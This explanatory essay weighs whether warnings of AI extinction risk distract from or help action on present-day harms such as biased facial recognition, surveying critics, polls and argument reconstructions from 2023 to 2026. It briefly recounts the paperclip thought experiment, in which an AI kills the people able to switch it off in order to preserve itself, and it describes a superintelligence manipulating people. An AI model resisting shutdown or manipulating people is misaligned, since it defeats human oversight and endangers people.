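# Does concern about existential risk from AI help or hinder action on present-day AI harms?

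## Two kinds of AI risk and the charge of distraction

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reduces concern about, or action on, the harms AI systems already cause. Critics of the AI industry made this claim widely from the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives began to warn publicly that AI might cause human extinction. They repeated it in the autumn of 2026, when a new round of warnings came from inside the AI companies. Their opponents hold that worry about existential risk makes people more willing to control AI as a whole, including its lesser dangers. Both sides have mostly asserted these causal claims without testing them, though political scientists in Zurich have since run experiments on the question.

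### Existential risk and present-day harms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the best-known illustration, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. Engineers give a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people in most fields, the seemingly harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system will make more if it stays switched on and has more material. So, without any malice, it may kill the people who could switch it off and turn their bodies into paperclips.

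The paperclip example depends on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have a sensible one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Nothing like the paperclip catastrophe has happened, so the case for the risk rests on argument and on extrapolation from existing systems.

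Present-day harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, misinformation, fraud, surveillance, and lost jobs. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail because a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect on a surveillance camera. According to the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, his was the first known case of its kind, and the same police department arrested other people too. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list more harms, including routine discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

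### Why "future versus current" is a poor label

The two camps don't divide well into one worried about the future and one worried about the present, though writers on the subject often describe them that way. Many people who fear extinction think it could come soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, in a post that Marcus (2026) quotes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The other camp also makes predictions, though safer ones. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) says that AI is sure to worsen inequality and that power-hungry governments will use it to undermine freedom, and counts both among the urgent risks.

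Much of the dispute is over how certain the risks are. Lazar and colleagues, for example, argue that if the people who warn of extinction believe existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If they believe instead that a system that dangerous needs a scientific advance nobody can foresee, then risks that need no such advance should come first. Lazar and colleagues assumed in May 2023 that most of those giving the warnings held the second belief. That is no longer a safe assumption for some people in the industry, as Hubinger's estimate shows.

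Other critics doubt that anyone can put a number on the risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the probabilities assigned to them. Anyone can check how often a coin lands heads by tossing it, they argue, but a survey of AI scientists about an unprecedented event collects only personal judgements. Multiplying those judgements by an enormous number of future lives then produces a figure that dwarfs every present concern. They also object on moral grounds that no such calculation should outweigh a violation of basic rights. Still, much of the disagreement is about probability. People who think the chance of extinction is negligible would object to a legislature spending even an hour on it, but they would hardly call it a distraction if they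 came to believe the chance was one in ten within ten years.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, blurs the line between the two kinds of risk in another way. Most writers on existential risk have pictured what she calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She also describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until society has lost its resilience and another shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are minor individually but significant in total.

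Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these is a larger version of a present-day harm. If catastrophe can happen this way, a rule against abusive surveillance is also a small measure against existential risk, and the two camps are partly working on the same problem. The scenario is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely such a collapse is. She also grants that not every social harm has existential implications. For example, a biased hiring program seriously harms the people it rejects but doesn't make the end of civilisation more likely.

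### The warnings of 2023 and the replies

The first warning of 2023 to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote about more than extinction. Of their four questions, one was about propaganda and another about the automation of jobs. They also wanted independent audits, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm that AI causes, all of which would help people whom AI is harming now. The first work they cite is a 2021 paper by Bender and others on the dangers of language models. Bender later became one of the sharpest critics of talk about extinction.

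In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn that AI could soon surpass people and learn how to destroy them. Within days, critics called such warnings a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told Fast Company that Hinton's warning drew attention away from more pressing threats. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for years.

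The most famous of the warnings came on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. The press release also calls it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel, but the widely quoted statement does not mention them. This omission helps to explain why critics objected less to what the organisers believed about present-day harms than to what the public and its representatives would hear.

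Whittaker returned to the subject in a keynote in Berlin on 5 June. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, reports her view that talk of extinction was an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that may never arrive.

In the same month, the editors of the journal *Nature* also urged readers, in a headline, to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to an extract on the AI Now Institute's website, they argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating AI firms. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes their conclusion that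 "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her work on bias in facial recognition, named the most tangible losses, which were money and lawmakers' time. In an extract from her book, reposted by AIPressRoom as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she wrote in October that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She still supported some work on lethal AI, and in the same passage recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons.

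Whittaker and Buolamwini come from campaigns for civil rights and against corporate surveillance, whereas Nick Clegg is a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom. He was president of global affairs at Meta when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Independent reported that he told the BBC "proximate challenges" must not be "crowded out" by speculative predictions. He had in mind the effect of AI-generated content on coming elections, which had to compete with those predictions for the politicians' limited time at the summit. DailyAI's *Nick Clegg* (2023) gives the plainest version of his reasoning, which is that time spent worrying about a distant danger is time not spent on an immediate one.

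Clegg used the same words for a different purpose. Whittaker and Buolamwini wanted stricter control of companies like Meta. According to Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, Clegg compared fears about AI to past "moral panic" over video games and the bicycle, and warned against regulating too early. He preferred rules for particular uses of AI to rules for the technology itself. Meta builds large AI models, so it has an obvious interest in that approach. Neither his motive nor Buolamwini's shows whether concern about existential risk crowds out attention to present harms. But their different aims show that people who agree that it does may still disagree about how to use the attention that would be freed.

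By the summer, people accused of distracting from present harms had responded. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking those risks seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, went further in the autumn. In remarks reported by GZERO Media, he said that people who fear a loss of control "have to support those who are warning about immediate harms" if they want to get anything done. This is the idea of positive spillover, that attention to one risk raises support for measures against another.

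### The revival in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people at the companies believe, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligent system, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slowdown within nine hours.

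The old charge of distraction was back in print almost at once. Philip Ball made it on 14 September in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). The fullest version appeared the same day in Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Lennard declines to guess whether the executives are sincere, but argues that warnings of extinction are "highly convenient" either way for an industry that would rather not deal with the damage its products are known to do. She sees the warnings drawing public attention away from that damage, and she is suspicious of their timing because they came just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

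Her observation about timing can also support the other side. Opposition to data centres grew during three years in which warnings of extinction were seldom out of the news, so those warnings cannot have prevented it altogether, though the timing alone cannot show whether it would have grown faster without them. In a survey from the same days, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm close to the Democratic Party, found that 80% of about 2,300 respondents expected widespread job losses in the next five to ten years, and 64% thought advanced AI would probably put human survival at risk one day. Franzen (2026) cites these figures in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and adds that a technology think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions. Even taken at face value, the figures show that both worries were common, but not whether either one strengthened or weakened the other.

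Some critics in 2026 had an objection other than distraction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that a decade of talk about doom has chiefly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take each new warning as a promise of what the technology will be able to do. His argument repeats the first of *Nature*'s complaints. If Marcus is right, existential warnings could hinder efforts to control AI even if the public never stopped caring about bias or fraud.

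In November, the distraction charge came from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who does not oppose AI and uses it in his own research and writing. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but he feared that once the panic settles on extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He expects to lose public debate about work, and with it a policy that would encourage firms to use AI to help their employees rather than replace them. Unlike Whittaker in 2023, Mollick does not dismiss the existential risk. His charge is therefore harder to answer by arguing that the risk is real, because a real risk can still take up too much of the conversation.

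### The question

Public attention, money and lawmakers' time are different things, and a society could lose some of one without losing any of the others. The critics, probably excepting Clegg, ultimately fear that governments will fail to hold AI companies and their customers responsible for the damage they do. Rules that hold them responsible, such as bias audits, disclosure duties and liability, are called accountability measures. A formal version of the distraction argument has several premises linking headlines about extinction to the failure to pass such rules. The first question to settle is whether attention to existential risk raises, lowers or leaves unchanged support for accountability measures.

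## What would count as distraction or spillover

Warnings of extinction might affect more than support for accountability measures. People in the debate conflate at least five outcomes, and often use evidence about one to argue about another.

| Outcome | What it is | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much people read, watch and talk about a harm | Counts of news stories, web searches and posts |
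| Concern | How worried people say they are when asked | Ratings from "not at all" to "very" concerned |
| Salience | How high the harm ranks among the things people think important | Questions about the most important problem or voting issue |
| Support | Whether people favour a particular measure | Questions about a named rule |
| Enactment | Whether a government adopts the measure | Laws, regulations and budgets |

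### How the five outcomes come apart

Each step in the table can happen without leading to the next. News may not make people worry, worry may not move the issue up their list of priorities, and the same is true of each later step, up to action by a legislature.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention to climate change and worry about it in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Attention seems to be more limited than worry, which fits poorly with the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis that a new fear displaces an old one.

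Attention still has some effect on concern. The University of Colorado's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds, made it seem more severe to them. The article also shows how easily salience is confused with concern. One of the researchers took a Gallup poll as a sign that concern about climate change was slipping, because 2% of Americans named it the country's most important problem, down from 5% in December. But that question measures salience, and someone can rank a pandemic first while being as worried about the climate as before.

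For AI, the gap between concern and salience was wide in the autumn of 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults about the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) also found the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities in a Gallup survey. If the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC samples are comparable, more than a third of adults were concerned that AI could threaten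 human survival but did not count it among their main voting issues.

Support for regulating AI was high even though salience was low. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But support may not lead to enactment, partly because politicians have little to fear from voters who favour a rule but vote on the price of groceries. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports for AP-NORC that eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so there was wide support for addressing both a present-day harm and an existential one. Yet most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), thought that neither the Trump administration nor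 Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Legislatures can also enact rules before the public supports them, for example by including in a long bill an audit rule that hardly any voter has heard of.

### People and institutions

People's attention is limited because they have limited time and can follow only a few things at once. Institutions also have limited space on their agendas, staff who know the subject, and money. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) used the term "carrying capacities" for the limits on how many problems the media and other public arenas can handle.

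Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, developed the idea into a theory that one issue gains attention only when another loses it. He distinguished the agendas of interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and government policy as a whole, with capacity shrinking from the first to the last. An American network newscast then had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when pollsters let them list as many as they liked.

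Zhu separated individual policymakers from policy because a politician's attention works like anyone else's, whereas the policy agenda consists of resources. He thought the budget was the best measure of that agenda. A minister may care equally about wrongful arrests and extinction but have only one team to assign. Institutions can sometimes grow, however. A newspaper can hire a second AI reporter, though its readers will have no more time to read. Zhu was sceptical about this possibility. He accepted that cable television had increased the volume of news, but saw little evidence that it had increased the number of issues covered, and he thought the audience's capacity was less likely to expand.

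Later evidence partly supports him. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, although some cooperated. The poll question may account for part of the competition. If each respondent names one problem, the percentages must add up to about 100, and none can rise unless another falls.

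It's also unclear whether existential risk and present-day harms are two issues or one. Zhu tested his theory on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and a recession, which are plainly separate issues. AP-NORC's figures have a single entry for AI. Warnings of extinction could move AI up the list, closer to health care, while taking a larger share of the attention AI gets. People who campaign against biased software would gain from the higher ranking but lose from the smaller share, and the net effect could help or hurt them.

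Institutions can also change while public opinion stays the same. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes AI ethics researchers' complaint that the alignment camp has diverted money and talent, recruited college students more effectively and got sympathetic people into influential positions. Some in the alignment camp dispute any such imbalance. If the complaint is right, a survey of the public could not detect the problem, because a regulator's priorities can depend on a few dozen appointments. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly think the experimental evidence weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

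### Level, share and the missing comparison

Whichever outcome is at issue, spillover is a difference between two situations:

spillover = (outcome for present-day harms when attention to existential risk is high) − (the same outcome when attention to existential risk is low and everything else is equal)

Attention to existential risk distracts from present-day harms if the result is negative and helps address them if it is positive. The sign can differ between outcomes. For example, the same warnings might reduce news coverage of biased hiring software but increase support for auditing it. The definition covers only effects in this direction. Attention to bias could also help or hurt efforts against existential risk, but that would be a separate effect requiring its own evidence.

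Only one of the two situations happens, so anyone comparing them has to estimate the other. A survey experiment does this by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups. Nobody can do the same with a country's newspapers or parliament, and most people compare the present with the past instead. An invented example shows how that can go wrong.

| Monthly news stories about AI | Before | After |
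|---|---|---|
| On present-day harms | 60 | 90 |
| On existential risk | 10 | 60 |
| On anything else | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Share on present-day harms | 60% | 45% |

By the later month, the number of stories about present-day harms had risen by half, but their share had fallen by a quarter. A critic can cite the smaller share and a defender the larger number, but neither figure shows what effect the warnings of extinction had. That depends on how many stories on present-day harms the papers would have run in the later month if stories on existential risk had stayed at 10.

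Suppose that without the extinction warnings, new products and lawsuits would have pushed coverage of present-day harms up to 100 stories a month. The papers ran 90 because editors gave some of the space to extinction, so the spillover is 90 − 100 = −10. The warnings displaced ten stories a month even though coverage grew. Now suppose the papers would have run only 80 without the warnings, because some of the reporters who wrote about facial recognition first came to AI through the extinction story. The spillover is then 90 − 80 = +10, and the warnings helped even though present-day harms made up a smaller share of AI coverage. The papers printed the same stories in both cases, so counting them more carefully cannot show which case is true.

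A topic's share of coverage is more informative when the total number of stories cannot grow. If the papers had kept to 100 AI stories a month while those on existential risk went from 10 to 60, only 40 would have been left for everything else, and present-day harms would have lost at least 20 of their 60 stories. On a front page limited to eight stories, a smaller share means fewer stories. Share may also matter for salience, since readers can judge the relative importance of two stories by how prominent each is.

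Published arguments about distraction often rest on whether attention to present-day harms has risen or fallen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction argument largely unsupported, in part because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown. Its examples include California's laws on deepfakes and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is good evidence against the claim that governments dropped present-day harms once they heard about extinction, but weaker evidence against the claim that they would otherwise have done more. Anyone who makes the second claim, however, needs some reason to think so, since it is always possible to imagine governments passing more laws.

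Researchers can get closer to the missing comparison when a new threat hits some places harder than others. Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, surveyed the same Canadians in December 2019 and May 2020 and compared areas with many and few COVID-19 cases. They found no significant effect of local cases on either the importance people gave to climate change or their support for carbon pricing. The study could detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations on importance and 0.25 on support, so it may have missed smaller ones. Canadians everywhere also saw the same national news, and a comparison between areas would not show a fall in concern common to the whole country.

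### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes them want more of the other, as with printers and ink. Bergquist and colleagues apply these terms to crises and add a third possibility, that two crises have no effect on each other.

In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out which of these fits AI. He was responding to an article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu listed harms that AI was already causing and told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander had criticised that line in an earlier post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Some of his readers had offered a better version of the argument,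 that public interest in AI is limited and the distant risk uses up attention that the near one needs.

Alexander tests this version on other pairs of worries. Nobody says we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry instead about police who fabricate evidence, because each worry makes people more suspicious of the police and so strengthens the other. Nor does anybody say we should stop worrying about obstruction in Congress and worry instead about new COVID variants in poor countries, because the two have too little to do with each other. If related worries reinforce each other and unrelated worries don't affect each other, few pairs are left that could compete. He then tries pairs that resemble the AI case, with a large speculative danger and a smaller present one, such as nuclear war and the civil war in Ethiopia, or pandemic preparedness and pneumonia. Setting one against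 the other sounds just as odd to him in these cases. He grants that two related worries could in theory be substitutes, but finds it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk should be almost the only example.

The weakness in Alexander's argument is that he mostly tests what people are willing to say. Campaigners may avoid attacking each other's causes out of politeness, as he suggests, while still competing for the same reporters. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, although few people would have openly argued for that shift.

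His argument is stronger on money, where he accepts that some concerns do compete. A charity or agency with a budget for disability must choose between research on cures and help for people who are disabled now. He doubts that this applies to AI, because the people who fund work on long-term risk would otherwise probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Whether or not he is right about the donors, he is asking where the money would otherwise have gone, as the definition of spillover requires.

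Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who follows AI closely, argued more generally in 2025, after the Zurich experiments appeared, that people should usually assume a charge of distraction is false. He said that explaining a new way in which something is frightening rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller and more often makes them seem larger. Likewise, he thought most measures against one kind of AI risk are neutral or helpful for the other. He allowed for exceptions when focus is limited, especially in politics, and when a fixed pool of resources has to cover everything. He also thought that AI ethics had done some damage to AI safety, because hostility to "AI ethics" in Washington had made politicians unwilling to listen to anything called safety.

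His case is strongest for concern, since there is no obvious limit on how many dangers a person can rate as serious. The exceptions he allows weaken his case more than he suggests, because they cover much of what legislatures and agencies do.

### One committee, one hearing

A legislative committee might have time for only one hearing on AI before the session ends. It could hear from workers whose employers' software has cheated them of wages, or from researchers who fear extinction. Suppose it chooses the researchers, so the workers get no hearing, but the testimony leaves members more worried about AI in general, including wage theft. The two risks are substitutes in that they compete for the committee's time, even though they are complements in that concern about one increases concern about the other.

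Alexander's rule that related worries are natural allies fails here because the worries are related. A hearing on an unrelated subject, such as fisheries, would not have taken the workers' place, because it would not have competed for the time set aside for AI. Mowshowitz's claim fits this case only because he makes an exception for limited resources.

The result depends on whether the committee would have held a hearing on AI without the warnings. If it took up AI only because of them, the workers would not have had a hearing either way, and the spillover is zero. If the warnings persuade the chair to schedule a second hearing, and the workers get it, the spillover is positive. So a critic who cites a case like this has to show that the number of hearings was fixed and that present-day harms would otherwise have got the hearing.

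The committee could also put both groups of witnesses in the same session. Bergquist and colleagues found some public support for such combinations when they asked Americans and Canadians to choose between pandemic economic recovery packages. Adding popular climate measures raised support for a package by 12 points in the United States and 14 in Canada. But people may like a package that deals with two problems even if worry about one hasn't strengthened worry about the other. The researchers recognised this and used their panel of Canadians to look for a change in priorities.

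## The case that talk of existential risk distracts, premise by premise

If a committee has time for only one hearing, warnings of extinction could crowd out a present-day harm. To show that they do, a critic needs to explain each step from the warnings to the neglect of present-day harms, and critics speaking to newspapers rarely have room for that. Torben Swoboda, a philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium, and six co-authors tried to fill in the steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They pieced the argument together from *Nature*'s editorial, a blog post by David Thorstad, and press reports about critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. They don't claim that any of these critics would accept all of it.

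### The argument and its four effects

The reconstruction has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future systems.
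2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. The logic is valid, but the wording makes the argument easier to attack than it needs to be. Premise 2 starts from all four effects together, so anyone who refutes one of them has stopped the argument. A real critic needs only one. Clegg worried about politicians' time, for instance, and his complaint would survive if the warnings had never attracted a dollar of investment. It is fairer to read the reconstruction as four separate arguments, and in practice Swoboda and colleagues do so. They ask three questions about each effect, with roughly these answers:

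| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established |
| Executives dominate debate | Partly; others speak too | More likely their existing power and money | It could, but companies everywhere lobby for self-regulation |
| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
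| Politicians legislate for future systems | Recent laws suggest not | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the AI Index, an annual statistical report cited by Swoboda and colleagues. They think ChatGPT explains this rise better than warnings about existential risk do, because its success both attracted investors and frightened people. That is plausible, but they don't test it against *Nature*'s explanation, and both could be true. ChatGPT could have started the boom and talk of all-powerful machines could have added to it, which is close to what Marcus believes. They also point out that extra money can pay for work on current harms, but it can equally pay for more of the products that cause them.

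On executives, they answer that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. This shows that executives can get a hearing without mentioning extinction, but it doesn't show that mentioning it gives them no extra help. Unlike tobacco executives, AI executives have come close to telling legislators that their product might end civilisation, and *Nature*'s editors suspected that this was part of what put a narrow group in charge of the discussion.

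Thorstad charged that companies use existential risk to look safety-minded and so escape pressure over nearer harms. The evidence about how companies frame the debate consists mainly of two news stories, and neither shows what companies emphasise to legislators. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini system "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, the press reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to risks. Google was reacting to a present harm that had embarrassed it, and OpenAI, if the complaint was right, wanted to keep every kind of harm quiet.

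Studies of what companies work on are more informative, though they don't settle the matter either. *Brainrot* (2026), which maps the priorities of AI safety work, reports that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary concern in generative AI development, and that cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction have gained attention over the last two years. So companies seem to have added catastrophic dangers to their concerns without dropping discrimination.

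But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, judged by citations, research on ethics and bias is far more prominent in academic work than in corporate work. It also reports that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release, rather than as a statistical problem that appears in use. The difference matters to job applicants, because a system can produce polite text about every ethnic group and still reject applicants from those groups at different rates. If companies have narrowed the meaning of bias in this way, people with a real grievance are worse off. However, nobody has shown that talk of extinction is the reason, and companies might well prefer the narrower meaning simply because it is easier to work with.

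On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite Biden's executive order, California's deepfake laws and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a Californian bill on catastrophic risk. Newsom objected partly because the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. His veto shows that a politician can listen to warnings of catastrophe and still reject a bill based on them. But these examples come from two American governments, and the Bletchley Park summit, which did emphasise existential risk, fits the critics' account better. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than habitat loss. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom Freire and colleagues cite, are more critical, arguing that influential governance agendas can create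 a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### How far the verdict goes

Swoboda and colleagues are right that proponents of the distraction argument have offered little evidence for it, but this doesn't show that the argument is false. For most of the causal questions, Swoboda and colleagues suggest another possible cause without ruling out the alleged one, and they give few examples.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation matters more for the choice of examples than for the reasoning. Anyone can check the reasoning, so the affiliation is no reason to dismiss it, but readers can't tell which contrary cases the team left out.

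The team also concedes that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, even if not a significant amount. For example, cleaning bias and toxic language out of a training dataset helps with present-day harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A company with a single data team would have to choose between the two kinds of work. A conclusion of that kind would satisfy most critics if the distraction turned out to be large, but the reconstruction can't measure how large it is.

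### Finite attention

The four effects mostly leave out the most direct way that warnings about existential risk could lead to neglect of present harms, which is by drawing attention away from them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe this in more detail than other critics do in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in Noema magazine in the summer of 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and his three co-authors are academics in Montreal.

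The argument starts from the premises that governments, academics and funders have limited capacity, and that public discussion tends to converge on a few subjects because people take cues from each other about what to attend to. If discussion converges on superintelligence, regulators and researchers will design their rules and solutions for it, and these may work poorly for other problems. For example, researchers who have to fill in a questionnaire about how their work might add to existential risk may think less about whether their models reinforce social biases.

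The claim about cues is the most useful part of the argument because it explains how a handful of warnings could have a large effect, even if nobody runs out of attention. An editor might commission a story about extinction because a rival paper ran one, and a minister might then give a speech about it because reporters keep asking. But the claim doesn't specify which subject people copy. Biased software may get less attention if they become interested in superintelligence specifically, but it may get more, at the expense of housing or transport, if they become interested in AI generally.

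Researchers, at least, don't seem to have abandoned fairness. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the share of AI ethics papers about fairness stayed near 40% between 2020 and 2025, and the share about privacy stayed near 22%. Over the same years, agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, as researchers turned towards attacking and defending large language models. Because these are shares within each field, they can't show whether ethics lost ground in AI research as a whole, or whether talented students who would have studied discrimination went into safety.

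Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that prioritizing known harms doesn't impair work on existential risk. Limited attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, since an hour spent on facial recognition is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. They also need to claim that work on present harms reduces existential risk. They have a decent case when the harm is manipulation. A superintelligent system without a body might have to talk people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, so teaching people to resist today's AI-assisted scams would help against both dangers. But the example of dataset cleaning shows that this won't hold for every harm.

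Their conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. They want some research on existential risk to continue, and they accept that discussing rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they worry that using such an emotive issue could backfire. But they reject making extinction risk a global priority, largely because they think extinction is extremely unlikely. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which everyone knows could happen and on which societies spend relatively little. So the case for giving extinction risk less attention depends on an estimate of that risk as well as on attention being limited.

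### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price argues that critics who dismiss the risk have the burden of proof backwards. The title of his reply to *Nature*'s editorial, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), sums up the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers later surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

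Price thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone should be far lower than for a shuttle with a crew of seven. He suggests, as a very crude upper limit, the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he estimates at one serious accident in ten million flights. So a critic would have to be almost certain that existential risk isn't real to set it aside. He argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain when leading scientists in the field were worried.

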